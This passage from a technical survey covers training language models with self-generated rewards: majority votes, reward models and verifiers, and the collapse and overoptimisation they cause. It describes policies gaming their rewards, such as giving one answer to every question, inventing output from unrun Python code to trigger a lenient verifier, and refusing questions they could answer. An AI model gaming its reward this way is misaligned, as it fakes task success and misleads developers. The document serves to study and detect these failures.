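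The harm depends on which outputs get the extra score. In best-of-N selection and GRPO, all the candidates for a question come from one generator. If the reward model adds 0.1 to everything the generator writes, the ranking stays the same, and so do GRPO's advantages, because the algorithm subtracts the group mean. General self-preference is therefore a bigger problem when a judge compares different models than when a reward model trains one.

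A bonus for agreement doesn't cancel in this way. On question A, the generator wrote both 12 and 15, but only 12 matches its usual answer. If the reward model would otherwise score 15 at 0.8 and 12 at 0.5, a bonus of 0.4 for matching the usual answer raises 12 to 0.9, above 15. The medical study can't show how large this bonus is, because it used only one answer per question from each generator.

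A developer could measure this leniency by building two reward models from different generators, training them with the same recipe and gold labels, and having both score many samples from each generator. The developer should compare the scores separately for correct answers, repeated errors and occasional errors. If each reward model mainly overrates the errors its own generator repeats, shared weights are causing the leniency. If both overrate the same errors, a different base model won't fix the leniency, since models from different companies also share some mistakes.

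## What happens when a generator is trained against self-made rewards

During reinforcement learning the policy changes in response to the reward, so a reward that ranks outputs well at the start may rank them badly later. Developers usually freeze a trained reward model, and the policy then drifts toward outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. If the reward is instead a majority vote over the policy's current samples, it changes along with the policy, which can raise its reward just by giving the same answer more often.

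### Optimising against a frozen reward model

Selection and training both favour the outputs that a reward model overrates. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a generator harder against a small model, the large model's scores for the generator's outputs rose and then fell.

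In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse the same pattern in best-of-N selection. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. They prove that average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, assuming that true quality is a fixed function of an output's rank under the reward model. When average quality rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold.

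A few overrated outputs can cause this. Suppose the top-scoring 1 percent of outputs are correct only 10 percent of the time, the next 19 percent are correct 80 percent of the time, and the remaining 80 percent are correct 40 percent of the time.

| Outputs to choose from (N) | Accuracy of the chosen output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 15% |

The reward model's score for the chosen output increases with each row of the table, so the peak at 12 can't be found from that score alone. The tuning method Khalaf and colleagues propose therefore needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores.

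This gap also appeared with the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained on gold labels, so it doesn't depend on self-made labels. A reward model trained on votes has the same weakness, plus the errors it learned from questions like A.

### A vote that moves with the generator

In 2025, Zuo et al. introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a policy on unlabelled test questions. It rewards each sample that matches the policy's majority answer, with a new vote at every step. He et al. derive the effect of this training on a single question.

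Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer in round $k$. With the current policy as the reference model, the KL-penalised optimum described earlier multiplies the probability of each rewarded solution by $e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. This gives

$$p_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

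So each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether or not that answer is correct. On question A, the odds of answering 12 start at 0.6 to 0.4. If $\beta=1$ and each round reaches its optimum, the probabilities are as follows.

| Round | 12 (wrong) | 15 (correct) | Something else (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
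| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The average vote reward on this question is the probability of answering 12, so it rises from 0.60 to 0.97 while accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.02. On question B, the same update does what the developer wants, raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.86, then 0.95 and 0.98.

He and colleagues prove that $p_k$ converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. The second condition comes from the proof in their appendix. Their main text assumes only that $p_k$ rises, which is not enough because a rising probability could level off at 0.9. If every update covers the whole distance, the remaining probability $1-p_k$ is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ each round, or 0.37 at $\beta=1$, and it shrinks more slowly with smaller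 updates. In the limit the policy gives only the majority answer, though the different solutions that lead to it keep their original relative probabilities.

The derivation also resets the reference model to the current policy in each round. Many training recipes instead keep the original model as the reference, and with $\beta=1$ the probability of 12 would then stop at 0.80. This offers little protection in practice because developers use much smaller penalties. He and colleagues tested $\beta=0.005$, which delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that value, the optimum for question A is indistinguishable from 1.

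The theorem was tested by training a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer never changed. Its share of the samples rose from between 7 and 15 percent to at least 98.5 percent within 50 steps. An answer therefore doesn't need a majority to take over, only more votes than any other. The rise was uneven. On one problem, the leading answer's share went from 26 percent at step 15 to 80 percent at step 20.

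The theorem covers only a single question. If it held for every question in a dataset, the policy's accuracy would end up at the original model's majority-vote accuracy, which is usually an improvement. In experiments, accuracy has ended up both above and below that level. He et al. applied TTRL to two Qwen2.5-Math models on a small set of contest problems. Single samples from the trained models were correct 48.9 and 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 37.3 and 50.8 percent for a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the original models, so the majority answer to some questions must have changed from wrong to right. In long runs on large datasets, accuracy instead falls far below where it started, which means some correct majorities must have been lost. Training on one question evidently changes the policy's answers to others.

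### Early gains, then one answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran vote training long enough to see both effects. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of three sets of mathematics problems, once with vote rewards and once with gold rewards, using 32 samples per question. They then measured accuracy on three other contests.

At first, training with votes worked about as well as training with gold labels. On the MATH training set and on 919 old AIME problems, the best accuracy with votes matched the best with gold labels. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 harder problems, accuracy with votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the accuracy that gold labels eventually reached, and then collapsed. The best accuracy with votes was roughly double the original model's on all three sets. Training on MATH with votes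 also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes over the data, as did training a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on DAPO.

Accuracy collapsed abruptly, and the vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped at the same point. The policy produced incoherent text for a stretch, and by step 1,200 it answered every problem with "1".

A policy that gives the same answer to every question is optimal under a live vote, because all its samples agree and earn full reward, whatever the question or the answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that answers "0" to all mathematics problems. In actual training runs the answer was "1", both for Shafayat and colleagues and in the collapse that *Don't Peek at the Answer* reports.

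Shafayat and colleagues suspect that hard datasets make this more likely because giving up on the problems is easier than learning to solve them. That fits the earlier collapse on DAPO, but the three sets also differ in size.

Freezing the vote removes the incentive to give every question the same answer. Suppose the developer takes one vote per question from the original model and keeps those answers as labels. A policy that always answers "1" then earns a reward only on the questions labelled "1". When Shafayat and colleagues tried this on DAPO, training was much more stable than with the live vote, and accuracy was about the same as the live vote's peak. Frozen labels don't correct a wrong majority, though, so they still reward 12 on question A.

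Accuracy can collapse even when the labels are frozen. In a deliberately extreme test, He and colleagues took eight samples for each of 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates on those samples, using the original votes as labels. The vote reward reached 1, while accuracy on three contests fell to zero. The policy never produced new samples during those updates, which probably explains why the result differed from the stable run.

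A reward model trained on votes behaves more like the frozen labels, because a policy that always gives the same answer scores highly only if the reward model overrates that answer. But if the developer regularly retrains the reward model on votes from the latest policy, agreement again feeds back into the reward, though more slowly.

### Different rewards fail differently

He et al. compared the majority vote with four rewards based on the model's confidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tuned the settings for each reward separately.

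| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |
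| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability for the tokens written | Repetitive text |

The last three failures follow from the reward formulas. The probability reward penalises length, so the policy learns to write less. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty, but the policy can then raise the average by repeating predictable text. A vote doesn't depend on a solution's wording, so it doesn't reward shortening or repetition.

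The ranking of rewards may not carry over to other models. Self-certainty was among the most stable rewards here, although it brought only small gains. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, however, self-certainty training collapsed in every setting. Majority voting there helped only the models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, improved at first but collapsed after about 500 steps.

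Training settings had a large effect on when collapse came. For majority voting, He and colleagues found the following:

- Splitting each batch of 64 problems into single-problem updates caused collapse within 20 steps. One update per batch was the most stable, probably because the rewards then still match the policy that produced the samples.
- With 32 samples per problem, collapse came within 180 steps, and with 16 samples within 220. With eight or fewer, training stayed stable for one pass through the data.
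- Low sampling temperatures made the policy settle on an early majority too quickly. A high temperature kept training stable for longer but lowered the best accuracy.

A majority vote over more samples more reliably selects the policy's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Training on these votes therefore pushes the policy more consistently toward that answer on each question.

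Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable for rewards of this kind, but their own results include an apparent exception. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on worked reasoning, received rewards that agreed with gold labels more than 80 percent of the time throughout its run. Agreement had fallen to near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model. The DeepSeek model might also have collapsed in a longer run, but the starting model matters at least as much as the settings. Greater size alone didn't delay collapse, since Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

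The generator's own verdicts were more reliable in one experiment. He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles and had each model check its own solutions. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but they then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both and improved from just over 60 percent accuracy to over 80 percent.

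Giving the same answer to every Countdown puzzle can't pass a correct check of this kind, because each puzzle has different numbers. But Countdown is about as easy to check as a task can be, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a model would judge proofs or medical images.

### Why small training sets are more stable

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes as the reward, on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the 32-, 128- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds. Training on the 40 problems of a single contest was also stable, which may explain why so much work on vote rewards uses small test sets.

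Part of the reason is that, with 32 problems, the policy soon gives the same answer every time it sees a given problem. Its samples then all earn the same reward, and the updates stop. Shafayat and colleagues give this explanation for their own stable run on 30 problems. A large dataset still has questions on which the samples disagree, so the policy can keep gaining reward by making its answers more consistent.

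He and colleagues add that the policy can fit a few problems with small, local changes. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The two explanations are compatible, since a policy that stops receiving updates also stops changing.

Even when training is stable, a policy trained on a small set of problems settles on its majority answers, including the wrong ones, though training on those wrong answers can still improve its answers to other questions. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *From the Inside Out* how much this can limit accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest and tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose from 7.5 to 22.1 percent with vote rewards and to 62.7 percent with gold rewards. The 62.7 percent is an upper bound, because gold rewards use the correct answers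 to the test problems. With vote rewards, the share of samples giving the majority answer rose much faster than with gold rewards, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125, once that share had reached its ceiling.

### What to plot and when to stop

The reward rises in all of these failures, so a developer needs other measurements to notice them. The most important is gold accuracy on a small labelled sample held out of training. The others need no labels: the share of samples that give the majority answer, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, the length of the solutions, and the KL divergence from the original model.

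With a plain majority-vote reward, the curves for average reward and majority share are identical, because each question's average reward is the share of its samples that match the majority answer. The curves differ if the reward includes something else, such as a formatting bonus, or comes from a trained reward model.

| Failure | Reward | Gold accuracy | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majorities become fixed | Rises toward its maximum | Levels off | Majority share near 1, entropy falls |
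| One answer to every question | Jumps to its maximum | Falls to almost zero | KL divergence jumps, entropy may rise or fall |
| Very short answers | Rises | Falls | Length and entropy fall |
| Repetitive text | Rises | Falls | Entropy falls, repeated passages |
| Exploited frozen reward model | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Majority share may look normal |

Entropy is the easiest of these to misread. He et al. saw it fall faster with vote rewards than with gold rewards. Shafayat et al. saw very high entropy after collapse, because the text before the final "1" was almost random. A developer who watches only for falling entropy would miss the second case.

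Counting final answers across different questions would show, without any labels, whether a policy has started giving many of them the same answer. If a quarter of the problems get the same answer, something has gone wrong, even if the samples for each question are consistent.

The labelled sample can be small. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of DAPO, roughly 170 problems, and used accuracy on those to choose the stopping point. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so that stopping point was close to the best for all of them. With 170 problems, the standard error can be almost 4 percentage points, so the sample is large enough to detect a collapse but not to find the exact peak. Testing every checkpoint on the same problems makes comparisons between them more precise.

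A reasonable rule is to save checkpoints often, stop once gold accuracy has fallen in several tests in a row while the reward is still rising, and return to the best checkpoint. The tests have to be frequent because some of the runs above collapsed within 20 to 40 steps. The gold labels used in these tests may help more if the developer also uses them in the reward.

Without any labels, the best signal to stop training is a reward that has stopped rising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* defines saturation as the first step at which the training reward reaches 99 percent of its maximum for the run. In its experiments with eight gold-labelled examples, most of the improvement came before that point. The maximum is known only after the run, so during training a developer has to judge by eye whether the curve has flattened. A flat curve doesn't show whether the policy has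 settled on right answers. A sudden jump in the reward may come too late to serve as a warning, since accuracy can fall at the same moment.

### Using collapse to compare base models

He et al. propose using the time a model takes to collapse to predict how much it would benefit from reinforcement learning with gold labels. A model whose usual answers are mostly correct should take longer to collapse under vote training and should also benefit more from gold labels. They therefore train each candidate model on votes and record its Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. Reward accuracy is the share of samples for which the vote reward equals the gold reward. On question A, it starts at 10 percent and falls to just under 1 percent after the three rounds in the table.

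Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later also improved more on the 2024 AIME contest when trained with gold labels. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this improvement at least as well as the usual measure, which is how often at least one of many samples is correct. That measure also fails on multiple-choice questions, where repeated guessing eventually finds the right option.

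To save computation, the experiments used settings that cause collapse quickly. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total. Training all seven models on gold labels for one pass through DAPO takes 6.66 billion, 5.6 times as many.

The evidence is weaker than the strong correlation suggests. Three models collapsed almost at once and four lasted more than 100 steps, so much of the correlation could come from the difference between those two groups. A developer choosing between two good models needs to rank models within the second group, and four models are too few to show how reliable that ranking is.

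He and colleagues also describe the method as needing no gold labels. That is true of the training, but finding the collapse step requires them, because the paper defines reward accuracy by comparing each vote reward with a gold one. A labelled subset or a label-free sign, such as a jump in the vote reward, would probably be enough, but they didn't test either. The 1 percent threshold could also miss a collapse. A policy that answers "1" to every problem has collapsed completely, but if "1" is right for 2 percent of the problems, its average reward accuracy is still 2 percent.

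## When wrong labels do little harm and when they mislead

Vote training can collapse, but before that point it often works nearly as well as training with gold labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* compares the improvements from the two methods in earlier papers. In six settings where the model didn't train on the test questions, vote training achieved 55 to 100 percent of the improvement from gold labels, with an average of 82 percent.

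This is puzzling because a vote adds no information to the generator's own answers. On question A the vote returns 12, and by He and colleagues' theorem, training on it makes 12 more frequent. Yet vote training also corrects some wrong majorities on questions outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of vote training on other problems, 13 of the 66 (20 percent) had a correct majority, compared with about 7 percent from resampling alone. Only 3 of the 68 initially correct majorities were lost.

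### One update for many questions

The theorem follows one question at a time, but reinforcement learning adds up the gradients from a whole batch and changes one shared set of parameters. If $g_i$ is the gradient from question $i$, the update for a batch of $B$ questions is

$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i, \qquad g_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij}\mid x_i),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the advantage of the $j$-th sample. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found that with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient caused less than 1 percent of the change in the policy's output on that question. The rest came from the other questions.

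A wrong label therefore has little influence on how the policy's answers to its own question change. The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions with a wrong majority answer and at least one correct sample. By a first-order estimate, the full vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them. The label on question A pushes the policy toward 12, but better arithmetic learned from the rest of the batch may push it harder toward 15. Wrong labels do serious damage when many of them push the policy in the same direction, which error coherence measures.

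### Shrinkage and misdirection

The vote update can be split into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp .$$

The shrinkage, $\beta$, is the fraction of the gold update that is missing from the vote's update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection, $R_\perp=\|E_\perp\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$, measures how far the update turns away from the gold direction.

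Independent random errors shrink the update on average but don't change its direction. If each gold reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$, and advantages are rewards minus the group mean, the expected update shrinks from $G_{\text{gold}}$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)G_{\text{gold}}$. With 30 percent of rewards flipped, it is 40 percent as long.

For wrong majorities, let

- $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions with a wrong label,
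- $s_e$ and $s_g$ be the typical sizes of the error (its part at right angles to the gold update) and of the gold gradient on one question,
- $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ be the average alignment between the errors on different questions, and between the gold gradients on different questions.

Alignment is 0 for unrelated vectors and 1 for identical ones. The misdirection is then

$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

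The formula follows from how vectors add. A hundred unrelated vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length about 10, because they mostly cancel, while a hundred identical ones add up to a vector of length 100. Gold gradients partly point in the same direction, so their sum grows faster than a sum of unrelated errors.

Suppose 30 percent of labels are wrong, errors and gold gradients are the same size, and the gold alignment is 0.02.

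| Questions in the batch | Misdirection, unrelated errors | Misdirection, error alignment 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.42 |

Without shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.08 turns the update by about 4 degrees, 0.22 by 12 degrees and 0.43 by 23 degrees. Larger batches remove the effect of unrelated errors even though 30 percent of the labels are still wrong. With aligned errors, the misdirection can't fall below $\varepsilon(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, so a developer has to make the errors fewer or less aligned.

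### Measurements on five models

The researchers compared rewards on identical samples by storing a compressed gradient for every response and reweighting it for each reward. They measured agreement between two updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the updates point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

Even two gold updates from separate sets of questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the cosine between vote and gold updates by the geometric mean of the gold–gold and vote–vote cosines. The corrected cosine, which sampling error can push above 1, was between 0.997 and 1.013 on three Qwen and two Llama models, and every 95 percent interval included 1. For the smaller Llama model, the interval ran from 0.92 to 1.07, so it does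 not rule out a moderate deviation from 1.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, vote errors were no more aligned across questions than updates from a random reward. Their average alignment was at most 0.0004, compared with 0.022 for gold gradients on questions with a correct majority.

The clearest evidence comes from rewards with similar error rates and different kinds of error, all tested on the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses:

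| Reward | Wrong rewards (%) | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5 | 0.997 |
| Gold, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4 | 1.011 |
| Gold, about 30% flipped at random | 30.8 | 1.036 |
| Gold, about 20% flipped by length | 20.4 | 0.287 |
| Gold, about 30% flipped by length | 31.4 | −0.129 |
| Match with one randomly chosen sample | 18.9 | 0.961 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.982 |
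| Response length alone | – | −0.415 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses. At 20 percent, it corrupted as many rewards as the random flips did, but it cut the update's cosine with gold to 0.29. At 30 percent, the update pointed slightly away from gold.

These comparisons exclude questions on which every sample was right or every sample was wrong, because gold rewards produce no update there. Rewards based on votes often still produce one, including on questions the policy never solves. When the researchers added the excluded questions back for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine barely changed (0.985), but misdirection within the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

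### Why the reward model's figure matters

A cosine of 0.982 corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. This deviation is small, but the interval (0.974 to 0.991) excludes 1, so larger batches wouldn't remove it. Unlike a vote, which decides each question separately, a reward model applies the same parameters to all of them, so a preference for confident wording, for example, affects every question in every batch. An 11-degree deviation hardly matters for one update, but if it keeps its direction over hundreds of updates, the policy moves steadily toward whatever the reward model overrates.

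The test used a general-purpose reward model that had not been trained on votes. Training on votes could help or hurt, since the reward model would mainly learn patterns that recur across questions. An isolated mistake, such as 12 on question A, might average out. But if the generator makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, the reward model could learn to favor it everywhere. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* doesn't report the corrected cosine for a reward model trained on votes, which would help settle this.

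The age of the labels also matters. At step 20, the researchers relabelled the policy's responses with the original model's majority answers. These labels were almost as accurate as fresh votes (correct on 33 percent of questions, against 35 percent), but they delivered only 63 percent of the gold component of the update, against 98 percent for fresh votes. A reward model trained once on the original votes may become less effective in the same way. Frozen labels were more stable than live votes in Shafayat and colleagues' long runs, so developers may have to trade some learning speed for stability.

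### How far the equivalence reaches

Even when each update points in the right direction, training with wrong labels may not match training with gold labels after many steps. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* trained Qwen3-4B-Base with votes and with gold labels on the same questions. After 20 steps, majority accuracy over 64 samples on MATH-500 rose from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes and to 0.845 with gold labels. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with gold labels. Training with votes therefore achieved about 90 percent of the single-sample gain but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy, because much of what the policy learned from votes was to give its usual answer more often.

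The vote errors also tended slightly to point the same way from one step to the next. Their average cosine across steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. Over the nine steps measured, they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would.

The runs lasted only 26 steps, while many of the collapses described earlier took hundreds. They also used a single Qwen model, and Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The gradient measurements are stronger evidence because they include Llama models.

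Error coherence may explain collapse. Once "1" wins the vote on many questions, those wrong labels all reward the same behavior and no longer cancel out. Small, very hard datasets have another problem. When Wang and colleagues observed collapse on 30 contest problems, the policy had almost no correct samples, so there was hardly any gold signal to outweigh the errors, and the same errors returned each time training revisited the problems.

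Even random errors can do harm. *Checking the Checkers* flipped all the rewards on randomly chosen questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with 40 percent of questions flipped, compared with 75.9 percent without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped. An update with the right average direction may still be too weak or noisy for stable training.

### Errors that the policy can learn to repeat

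Some errors start out rare and become common because the policy learns to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on decimal addition and subtraction with a verifier whose mistakes they controlled. Random errors delayed learning, as did a rule that rejected correct answers in a particular format, since the policy learned to avoid it.

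Rules that accepted wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one, it soon accepted almost everything the policy wrote, so nearly all samples earned the same reward and learning stopped. When the verifier accepted every response containing a particular word, the effect depended on the word. With "Certainly", the policy mostly added the word to ordinary solutions, and accuracy levelled off. With "python", the policy wrote code that it couldn't run and invented the output. *Checking the Checkers* reports an accuracy of 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent with a correct verifier.

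The outcome depended on how often the policy already produced the trigger and how much reward the trigger added. The initial error rate did not reliably predict it, since even a very low rate could end in collapse.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied shared errors directly in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication questions, using a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. They varied how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the total number of errors fixed.

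Training makes a wrong answer more probable on questions where it is rewarded and, through a negative advantage, less probable on questions where it is rejected. Both effects spread to other questions through shared parameters. Under simplifying assumptions, the wrong answer becomes more probable if the share of its probability on questions that reward it, weighted by how strongly the questions affect each other, exceeds the policy's overall pass rate.

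Before training, the wrong answers received 12.8 percent of the probability on accepted answers, averaged over questions. When every question had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5 percent, and the policy ended at 97.4 percent accuracy. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0 percent and accuracy at 84.0 percent. The increase from 12.8 to 16.0 percent is within the experiment's uncertainty, but at a learning rate three times higher the share rose by 60 percentage points. With a separate copy of the model for each question, the number of questions sharing an error no longer affected the result.

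Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier that had both kinds of error. One removed the wrong answer common to all questions, and the other removed the wrong answers specific to single questions. Both removed the same number of errors, yet the first repair left the policy 8 points more accurate than the second, or 38 points at the higher learning rate. The model had about 100,000 parameters and the researchers planted the errors, so the size of these effects may not carry over to language models.

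### What a generator takes from its judge

Yue and Vance (2026) tested which of a judge's errors spread to new questions in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, they trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The models received a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer, and 0.5 for abstaining.

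Yue and Vance compared the effect of each error on new questions with its effect on training questions:

| What the judge did | Effect on new questions, as a share of the effect in training |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers by an arbitrary rule | 0.01 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 0.09 |
| Accepted long answers | 0.67 |
| Rejected correct answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

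When a wrong answer to a single question was accepted, the policy memorised that answer, but when labelling errors had a visible pattern, it learned a rule from them. One such pattern involved capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 such questions among the 750 used for training, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused 98 percent of new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. It still named capitals of present-day states, and when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94 percent of the questions it had refused.

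To test whether those 12 verdicts were responsible, Yue and Vance took a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and they changed only those verdicts. The model refused 5 percent of the known former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90 percent when it rejected them. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges were uncertain about the same answers.

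Labels from the policy's own majority vote worked much better. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers per question from the policy and used the majority answer as the label if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score was 0.2 points lower than with the answer key (interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above), and the models refused only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals they had known.

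These votes worked partly because the policy could abstain and the labels were frozen. They failed when the policy was overconfident. On TriviaQA, Qwen's answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of 32 samples agreed, so the threshold of 20 rewarded too many errors. The result was 3.4 points below training with the answer key. Developers need some gold labels to choose the threshold. Votes may also compare better with gold labels on factual recall than on other tasks, because learning one country's capital doesn't reveal another's. In mathematics, gold labels on some problems can improve the method used on others, as the gap in majority accuracy on MATH-500 suggests.

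### Errors on likely and unlikely outputs

The damage from a wrong score also depends on how often the policy writes the output that received it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a simplified policy on a single question. If outputs don't influence one another, the push toward an output is its probability times its advantage.

Suppose the best output has probability 0.01 and true reward 1, a mediocre one has probability 0.30 and reward 0.8, and the rest have reward −1. The average reward is −0.44. The push toward an output is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is $0.01\times1.44=0.014$ for the best output and $0.30\times1.24=0.372$ for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves toward the mediocre output about 26 times as strongly as toward the best one. If the reward model wrongly scores the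 mediocre output at −1, the policy moves away from it and toward the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error has no upper limit as the best output becomes rarer.

They also prove that errors on very improbable outputs have little effect for a long time. When the majority answer to a question is wrong, however, a vote gives full reward to the policy's most probable answer, where an error has the most influence. Their analysis doesn't account for how other questions in the batch can help with question A.

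The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests with two constraints. When one was much easier, giving half the reward for each constraint could leave the policy satisfying only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it to satisfy both. But if the policy almost never satisfied both constraints at the start, rewarding only full success would give it little to learn from.

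They then adjusted ranking accuracy, the usual test for reward models, to ignore mistakes on outputs that score below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than the original, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

### Choosing a verifier by its accuracy

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found the same difficulty when language models graded medical, legal and financial answers against lists of criteria. They measured how well each verifier agreed with three stronger reference models, then used the verifier to train Qwen3-8B. These are some of the results on difficult medical questions:

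| Training verifier | Agreement with reference models (F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| No training | – | 0.16 |

Across all three fields, two cheap verifiers came within 1 to 3 points of the best one on average. Grading with them cost an estimated 98.8 to 99.7 percent less than grading with the reference models. Plesner and colleagues picked these verifiers after seeing the results, didn't repeat the runs with controlled random seeds, and never trained a policy with a reference model. The savings are therefore more certain than the small differences in quality.

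Qwen3 8B is the important exception. It agreed with the reference models as often as Gemma 4 26B did, yet training against it left the policy well below its starting score. The policy and verifier were the same model in this run, but the 4-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policies also ended below their starting scores with this verifier, so leniency toward its own errors may not be the cause. Plesner and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. A short trial run that tracked gold accuracy would have exposed the problem, which the agreement score did not reveal.

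## Correcting the reward with evidence from outside the generator

To correct wrong majority labels, a developer needs information from outside the generator. It can come from a few known answers, worked solutions, program execution, formal proof or other models' answers. These sources differ in how hard they are to obtain and in how many errors they share with the generator.

### A few known answers

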